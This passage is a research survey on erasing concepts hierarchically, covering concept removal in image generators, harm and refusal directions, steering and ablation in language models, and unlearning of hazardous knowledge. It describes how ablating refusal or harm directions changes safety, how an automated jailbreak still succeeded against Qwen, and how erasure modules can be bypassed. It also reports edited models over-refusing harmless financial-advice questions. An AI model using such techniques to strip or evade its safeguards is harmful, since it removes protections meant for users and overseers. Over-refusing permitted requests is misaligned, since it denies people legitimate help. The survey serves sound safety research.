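The first step sorts the concepts into groups. The researchers cluster them by similarity and then ask a language model, GPT-4o, to name a parent for each cluster, so that jay, macaw and bald eagle go under "bird". Each group shares one low-rank adaptation (LoRA) module, which adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix:

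output = Wh + ABh

Here h is a text embedding, and the module sits in the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Ordinary LoRA training adjusts both A and B, but Tu and colleagues fix B so that its rows are orthogonal to the main directions in embeddings of phrases that describe the parent. For the parent's own embedding, Bh is then close to zero, so the module adds almost nothing, no matter how training changes A. A macaw's embedding also has a part outside those directions, which the module acts on. This resembles editing the difference vector, macaw minus bird, though the module spans several dimensions and the researchers never compute the difference.

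They erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content, and tested 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities for damage. The table shows the effect of removing the grouping, and then of also removing the protection for the parent. The parent score is CLIP's measure of how well images match the parent's name.

| Version | Erased concepts recognised | Surviving concepts recognised | Parent score | Size of modules |
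|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.83% | 72.94% | 26.21 | 7.11 MB |
| One module per concept | 6.04% | 72.50% | 25.98 | 28.5 MB |
| One ordinary LoRA module per concept | 5.40% | 67.81% | 25.19 | 28.5 MB |

Grouping made almost no difference to erasure, which changed by 0.2 percentage points, but it cut the modules' parameters to a quarter, because the 64 erased concepts fall into 16 groups and each group needs only one module. The saving depends on how well the concepts cluster. All 30 celebrities go under "person", but the 30 objects need 14 groups, eight of which contain a single object. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective at suppressing concepts that have little in common.

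Protecting the parent concept helped contain the erasure. Without this protection, recognition of surviving concepts fell by nearly five points and the parent score fell by 0.79. The 0.79 drop is modest but real on this scale, since another method that reduced the model's output to noise still scored 22.3.

Much of this benefit may not come from the hierarchy. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues froze B at random values instead of choosing it from the parent's embeddings. The parent score rose from 25.19 with ordinary LoRA to 26.08 with a random B and 26.21 with the parent-based one, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain came from restricting the module, regardless of which direction it avoided. The choice of B mattered more for surviving concepts. Recognition of celebrities rose from 79.1% with ordinary LoRA to 81.1% with a random B and 83.4% with the parent-based one, and recognition of objects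 rose from 56.5% to 59.9% and 61.5%. The random version is the right control for a claim about hierarchy, and the parent-based B beats it by about two points on these surviving concepts.

Tu and colleagues also tried finer parents, splitting the celebrities by gender, then by occupation, then by skin colour. The parent score rose from 26.09 to 26.51. These splits produce combined categories, such as white male actors, rather than successive edits at several levels of a tree. Tu and colleagues report only the parent score for this test, so it is unclear whether the finer groups changed erasure or protected other celebrities. The scores also aren't strictly comparable if the finer parents came with more specific prompts.

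### Erasing a whole brand

A company that receives a takedown request may have to remove everything under a parent concept, such as all of Disney's characters. *DYME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case, ErasureBench-H, with 27 brands, 73 series and 300 characters. For instance, the brand Disney includes the series *The Lion King*, which includes the character Simba.

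DyME trains a separate LoRA module for each concept and keeps the modules off by default. When a prompt requires erasing a character, the system switches on that character's module. To erase a series or brand, it combines the modules of all the characters under it, up to 62 at once, by averaging their predictions at each step. This is the image-generation equivalent of using a rule to spread an edit from a parent concept to its children.

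Modules for similar concepts tend to change the image in similar directions and interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues therefore train the modules to make orthogonal changes, both on the training prompts and in the weights. When a prompt named two everyday concepts targeted for erasure, at least one survived in 2% of images with this training and in 40% without it. The concepts in that test were listed by name, so the result shows how well edits combine, not whether erasing a parent concept by name also erases its children.

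The next table shows how often an image still contained at least one character from the target. It divides series and brands into thirds by their number of characters. SalUn retrains the weights most relevant to the target.

| Target | No edit | MACE | SPM | SalUn | DyME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single character | 72.5% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Small series | 90.5% | 11.5% | 43.0% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
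| Medium series | 93.0% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| Large series | 95.5% | 5.0% | 67.5% | 44.5% | 17.5% |
| Small brand | 86.5% | 13.0% | 43.0% | 37.5% | 6.5% |
| Medium brand | 90.0% | 3.9% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Large brand | 92.0% | 4.5% | 60.5% | 49.0% | 51.0% |

DyME works well for characters and small groups, but it erases less reliably as the parent concept grows. For large brands, half of its images still show a character, compared with 4.5% for MACE. This may be because DyME averages its modules' predictions. If 50 modules are active and only one suppresses Simba, that module supplies a fiftieth of the combined prediction. A larger brand also gives the checker more characters to find, which makes the test stricter for every method.

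Liu and colleagues nevertheless rank DyME first at every level, because they combine erasure and preservation scores in a harmonic mean. MACE erases brands partly by damaging the model's ability to generate other concepts. For large series, it preserved other concepts in 7% of images, against 51.5% for the unedited model. DyME matches the unedited model exactly in all these preservation tests, because prompts for other concepts activate none of its modules. For large brands, however, even the unedited model passes the preservation test in only 7.5% of images, so that test provides little evidence about containment at the top of the hierarchy.

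DyME's perfect preservation also assumes that the system knows which concepts a prompt involves. Liu and colleagues used a fixed template that names the target, which makes this easy. A prompt that describes a lion cub on a rock above the savanna, without naming Simba, might not activate any modules. A user with a copy of the model could also leave the modules out.

DyME needs one module per character to erase a brand, whereas Tu and colleagues use the hierarchy to reduce the number of modules by grouping many children under one. DyME's extra modules might improve coverage, but its experiments don't include a version with a single module trained on the brand's name or on a mixture of its characters. Comparisons with MACE, SPM and SalUn can't show whether the extra modules help, because those methods differ from DyME in too many other ways.

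## Removing a hazardous category from a language model

A language model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still know how, whereas an image generator that no longer draws cars has lost them for most practical purposes. Developers who want to remove a hazardous category from a language model may therefore try to stop its harmful answers or to remove the knowledge behind them. The closest comparison between a general harm direction and directions for many kinds of harm looked at the model's answers, and it was too small to show which works better. Studies of knowledge removal seldom report results by subtopic, though a few show that removal damages harmless knowledge more when it is close to the target.

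### One harm direction against fifty-five

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, the study of 55 kinds of harmful content introduced earlier as *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*. They used CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories with five subconcepts each. Fraud and deception, for example, includes phishing, identity theft and counterfeiting. For each subconcept, they trained a linear probe to tell 10 harmful prompts from 10 harmless ones. All 55 probes used the same 10 harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

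The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and edited what its attention layers add to the hidden state, not the hidden state itself. The probes averaged 0.90 accuracy on held-out data, but that data was only two prompts, a tenth of the 20. On new sets of harmful requests and maths problems, the probes together averaged 0.65.

Shah and colleagues then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. They looked for the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, which they call the dominant direction. Its share was at least 95% in every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors are equally long and equally far apart, a share that large means any two have a cosine of about 0.95 or more. The directions in Qwen2 7B were also close to one-dimensional, though less so.

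To test safety, the researchers ablated either the dominant direction or the whole span in five layers, then gave the model 100 harmful prompts. A second model judged the answers. The table shows how many of the 100 it judged safe:

| Model and place of the edit | No edit | Whole span | Dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states | 89 | 94 | 92 |
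| Qwen2 7B | 92 | 94 | 92 |

These differences are too small to rank the methods. If an edit changes only two answers, both will change in the same direction half the time by chance. Even the gain from 89 to 94 is inconclusive, because five changes would all go the same way by chance one time in 16. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also look noisy. In the main Llama experiment, accuracy fell from 55% to 51% after the researchers ablated the span but rose to 60% after they ablated the dominant direction, and there is no obvious reason why removing a harm direction should improve general knowledge.

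The whole-span edit may also have removed much less than the span. The researchers say they ablated every harm direction with the formula for a single direction. If they ablated them one at a time, without first making them orthogonal, most of the span would remain. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.95, 0.31) have a cosine of 0.95. If the hidden state is (0, 1), ablating the first direction changes nothing, and ablating the second leaves about (−0.30, 0.90), which has 95% of the original length. Removing the plane that contains both directions would leave zero. Ablating 55 nearly parallel directions in turn would therefore do little more than ablating the dominant one, which could explain why the results are so similar.

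### Steering along the dominant direction

Steering against the dominant direction was far more effective than ablation. Applied to Llama's attention outputs, it made nearly all the answers safe with a small drop in MMLU score. It also cut the success rate of an automated attack, which rewrites prompts until the model complies, from 94% to 50%. Strong steering also worked better than ablation in the four-word model.

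The effect was less reliable elsewhere. Steering Llama's hidden states did not consistently increase the share of safe answers, which peaked at about 92%. In Qwen, steering greatly reduced but did not eliminate unsafe answers to ordinary harmful prompts, and the automated attack still succeeded every time.

Shah and colleagues did not steer along the directions for individual subconcepts, so these results do not show that a general direction steers better than specific ones. They derived the dominant direction from all 55 sets of labels, so it is not a flat baseline. A flat baseline would be a single probe trained on the same 550 harmful prompts with only the label "harmful".

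They also report safety only as a total, so coverage of the 55 subconcepts is unknown. Even if the results were broken down, a hundred prompts would average fewer than two per subconcept.

### Why the directions may look alike

The shared harmless prompts may themselves make the 55 directions similar. This is easiest to see with differences in means. Write μₖ for the average hidden state on subconcept k, μ for the average over all the harmful prompts, and s for the average over the harmless ones. Then

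μₖ − s = (μₖ − μ) + (μ − s)

The last term is the same for every subconcept. It contains harmfulness, but also anything else that separates CatQA's questions from Alpaca's instructions, such as phrasing or typical subjects. If this shared part is four times as long as each subconcept's own part, and the subconcepts' own parts are orthogonal, the cosine between any two directions is 16/17, or about 0.94.

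The 55 probes would be somewhat similar even if the harmful and harmless prompts did not differ at all, because the same ten prompts shape all of them. If someone drew 56 sets of ten prompts from the same source and subtracted the average of the last set from the average of each of the others, the expected cosine between two differences would be about 0.5, because both would contain the same random error from the last set. Probe weights are not differences in means, so this figure is only a guide.

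The words that activated the probes most strongly also suggest that the probes detect something besides harm. The top ten words for weapons in layer 16 and the top ten for data theft in layer 19 shared nine words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

A general contrast set can still be useful for steering. *SafeSteer* (2025) computes a vector for each category of harm. On CatQA, vectors computed against ordinary Alpaca prompts reduced unsafe answers more than vectors computed against harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones. So the dominant direction may still work as a steering vector when the contrast set is shared, but sharing the set weakens the claim that harmfulness itself is nearly one-dimensional.

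Zhao, Huang and colleagues found much more variety with the same taxonomy in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They computed each category's direction as a difference in means at the last token of the user's instruction. In Qwen2 7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of only 0.6 with the directions for the other categories. They used 11 broad categories and one token per prompt, while Shah and colleagues used 55 subconcepts and every token, so the dimensionality of harm seems to depend on how researchers measure it.

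Another result from Shah and colleagues suggests that the single direction misses something. After ablating each subconcept's direction, they trained a new probe for it, and the new probes still averaged about 0.87. Because these probes are linear, their success shows that linear information remains. This is unsurprising, since linear erasure requires equal class means, and ablating a probe's weight vector need not make them equal. Shah and colleagues instead infer that each subconcept may have a nonlinear representation.

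They also grouped the 55 directions by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. The average agreement was 0.0003, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. With ten prompts per subconcept, the small differences between directions may be mostly noise. The taxonomy is also a questionable standard, because it puts investment scams under economic harm but phishing under fraud and deception, and it separates "weapons" from "weapon making".

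### What is particular to each kind of harm

Zhao and colleagues made a small comparison of a general direction and specific ones. They gave Qwen2 instructions from the hate category, asked whether each could cause harm, and pushed the hidden states away from harmfulness. An edit succeeded if the model answered "No". The direction for hate succeeded in 100% of cases, the average direction for all categories in 52%, and the direction for political campaigning in 32%.

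This result favours the specific direction, but it covers one category in one model and measures the model's judgement rather than the harm in its answers. Edit size could also matter, because the average of 11 unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.6 has a length of about 0.8 and would make a weaker edit unless rescaled. The direction for adult content also scored 100%, although CatQA puts adult content and hate in separate categories, so choosing a direction by its place in the taxonomy would have missed it.

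Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, split each direction into a general part and a specific part. They avoided the shared-contrast problem by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as growing illegal cannabis indoors and growing tomatoes. They used 100 pairs for each of the 11 categories and another 100, drawn from all the categories, for the general direction. The specific part, which they call the category residual, is what remains of a category's vector after projecting out the general direction. It resembles a difference vector but is orthogonal to the general direction by construction. They added each residual to the hidden states of harmless instructions in three models and asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and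 violence made the models much more likely to answer yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the rest, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect. The ranking was similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

Removing only the general direction might therefore leave a recognisable harm signal for hate or adult content, but a less recognisable one for fraud. The researchers did not test this directly, because they added residuals instead of removing the general direction.

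Judgements of harm also did not reliably lead to refusals. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate raised harmful judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by just 5.1 points but led to refusals in 7.1% of cases.

The most important result for difference-vector edits is that adding a residual at one layer usually moved the hidden states at later layers towards the general harm direction, and by more than adding random orthogonal vectors did. An edit that leaves the parent's component unchanged at one layer can therefore change it at later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that ablating orthogonal refusal directions strongly affected the usual difference-in-means direction.

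### Different kinds of refusal

Refusing is separate from recognising harm, and it too has several kinds. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 of them in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals because a request is unsafe, because it is incomplete, or because the model lacks the ability. Many pairs of these directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6.

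Steering along any of these directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the highest strength reported for Gemma 2 9B, every direction produced refusal rates of at least 92% on both. The wording of the refusals varied. Some directions led the model to stress that it is not human, while others led it to cite the law or say that it did not understand. In terms of the hierarchy, each specific direction seems to combine the general tendency to refuse with a particular style.

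Joad and colleagues also ablated these directions. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reduced refusals broadly, while directions from single kinds often transferred poorly. Using varied examples of the parent therefore improved coverage, as it may have in the steering experiments on animals and countries. Joad and colleagues did not compare ablating the mixed direction with ablating the span of all 11 single-kind directions.

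Adding dimensions to a subspace does not guarantee that it covers the whole category either. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) built subspaces of one to five dimensions and found that even five did not capture refusals outside safety contexts. According to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), steering successfully along a direction does not show that it is the only direction involved, or that editing it will leave useful behaviour unchanged.

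### Suppressing harmful answers

Removing weights can affect more types of harm than the differences between their directions suggest. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight helps a model produce harmful answers. They then set the weights that helped most to zero, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. This removed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights.

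To test coverage, the researchers chose the weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech. They excluded training examples that involved both. In almost every pairing, the model gave substantially fewer harmful answers in the second category, even when the researchers prevented it from refusing. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, while those for a harmful category and a set of trivia questions hardly overlapped.

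Editing one child concept thus also affected its siblings, which helps if the aim is to remove all harmful answers. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a similar earlier observation, that training a model to unlearn some harms also reduced others not in the training examples.

Orgad and colleagues found that the edited models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, and that performance fell most on instruction following. CatQA counts financial advice as a harm category, so whether these refusals mean the edit spread too far depends on whether the policy allows such advice.

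The edit also left much of the knowledge in place. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The same method could not remove factual knowledge without also damaging other abilities. This suggests that willingness to give harmful answers is easier to separate from the rest of a model than knowledge is.

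*RepSelect* (2026) makes the same distinction by testing on answers that encourage animal abuse. These answers were chosen because they require no specialist knowledge, so any change reflects the model's tendencies. Each harmful example has a harmless counterpart that changes only the harmful concept, for instance by replacing "torture" with "nurture".

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Most studies of knowledge removal use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous technical subjects. *ICCU* (2026) reports 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each subset covers many subtopics, and a single accuracy figure hides the differences between them. Studies often report side effects as a single figure too. *ICCU*, for example, pools the 57 subjects of MMLU, which include virology, law and American history.

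*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) shows that an overall benchmark score can understate the damage to subjects related to the removed category. Its method moves hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that developers can then remove. Removing hazardous biology lowered the MMLU score, and ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions. The average drop in accuracy was about 7 to 17 times as large in those subjects as in the others. At those proportions, a four-point drop in the overall score would mean a loss of 15 to 20 points in biology and health.

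The new method and RMU, an established technique that retrains a model to disrupt its hidden states on hazardous text, both damage knowledge of the subjects most closely related to the target. In one of the tested models, accuracy on these subjects was 60.4% after RMU and 59.8% after the new method.

*RippleBench* (2025) measures in more detail how far the damage spreads. It starts from 584 topics drawn from WMDP's biology questions and adds questions about topics at increasing distances from them, for about 353,000 questions in all. One removal method, ELM, did the most damage close to the target, and accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. Two others, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses at every distance. The benchmark measures distance by the similarity of the topics' text embeddings, so a hazardous subtopic, its parent and a harmless sibling could all be equally close to the target.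 Lost accuracy at a given distance could therefore mean that a method removed related hazardous knowledge, as intended, or that it damaged harmless knowledge.

For this reason, harmless sibling questions must be written carefully. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write questions on the boundary between general biology and expert virology, such as what cytomegalovirus is. An unlearned model that can no longer answer such questions has lost ordinary medical knowledge.

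Articles outside a category can also contain knowledge that belongs to it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a small model on Wikipedia and compares two filters for removing biology. The narrow filter removes only articles labelled as biology. The broad one also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science, the sibling categories most likely to contain biology. The narrow filter therefore leaves in the biology found in medical articles, while the broad one removes it along with everything else in those sibling categories.

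Removing knowledge of one hazard seems to have little effect on other hazards, unlike suppressing harmful answers. *SoSBench* (2025) tested models after RMU had targeted biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models gave slightly fewer harmful answers to scientific requests, but the improvement was mostly in biology and did not extend to other fields. This makes sense if the model's willingness to answer is common to many harms while the facts are specific to each.

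Tests on untrained topics exist, but mainly for less dangerous material. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) removes facts about historical events and public figures, and sorts the knowledge to be kept into 16 tiers by how close it is to the removed facts. Five tiers appear only in the test, so good results on them cannot come from training on them. A similar test for hazards would also leave some dangerous subtopics out of training. For example, training could cover several families of pathogens, and the test could check whether removal extended to another family.

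### Subtracting the siblings

The nearest direct test of a hierarchy-aware edit for knowledge comes from medicine. *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (2025) removes selected knowledge from a model that handles images and text. Its method ablates the direction

d = (mean for the target) − (mean for its siblings)

The comparison version ablates the target's mean without subtracting anything. At every level of the hierarchy, it removed more of the target knowledge but did even more damage to the knowledge that should have survived.

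The result agrees with the four-word model, where ablating the whole dog vector also removed what dogs share with other mammals, while ablating the dog–cat axis did not.

But the comparison version is a weak baseline because it uses a raw mean, which includes whatever is typical of the model's hidden states on any text as well as everything the target shares with its siblings. Most flat methods subtract the mean for unrelated text, which removes much of what is typical of any text. Since the experiment doesn't test such a method, it shows that some contrast is necessary but doesn't establish that siblings are the best choice.

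A brief search found no study that compares parent labels with child labels for removing a hazardous category from a language model, using the same examples and scoring each child and each harmless sibling separately. Shah and colleagues come closest for harmful answers, but both of their edits depend on child labels. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) reports that separate vectors for each category suppressed unsafe pictures more selectively than one global vector did, but it tested image generators. For hazardous knowledge, no study appears to have made even the simpler comparison between one general direction and several specific ones.
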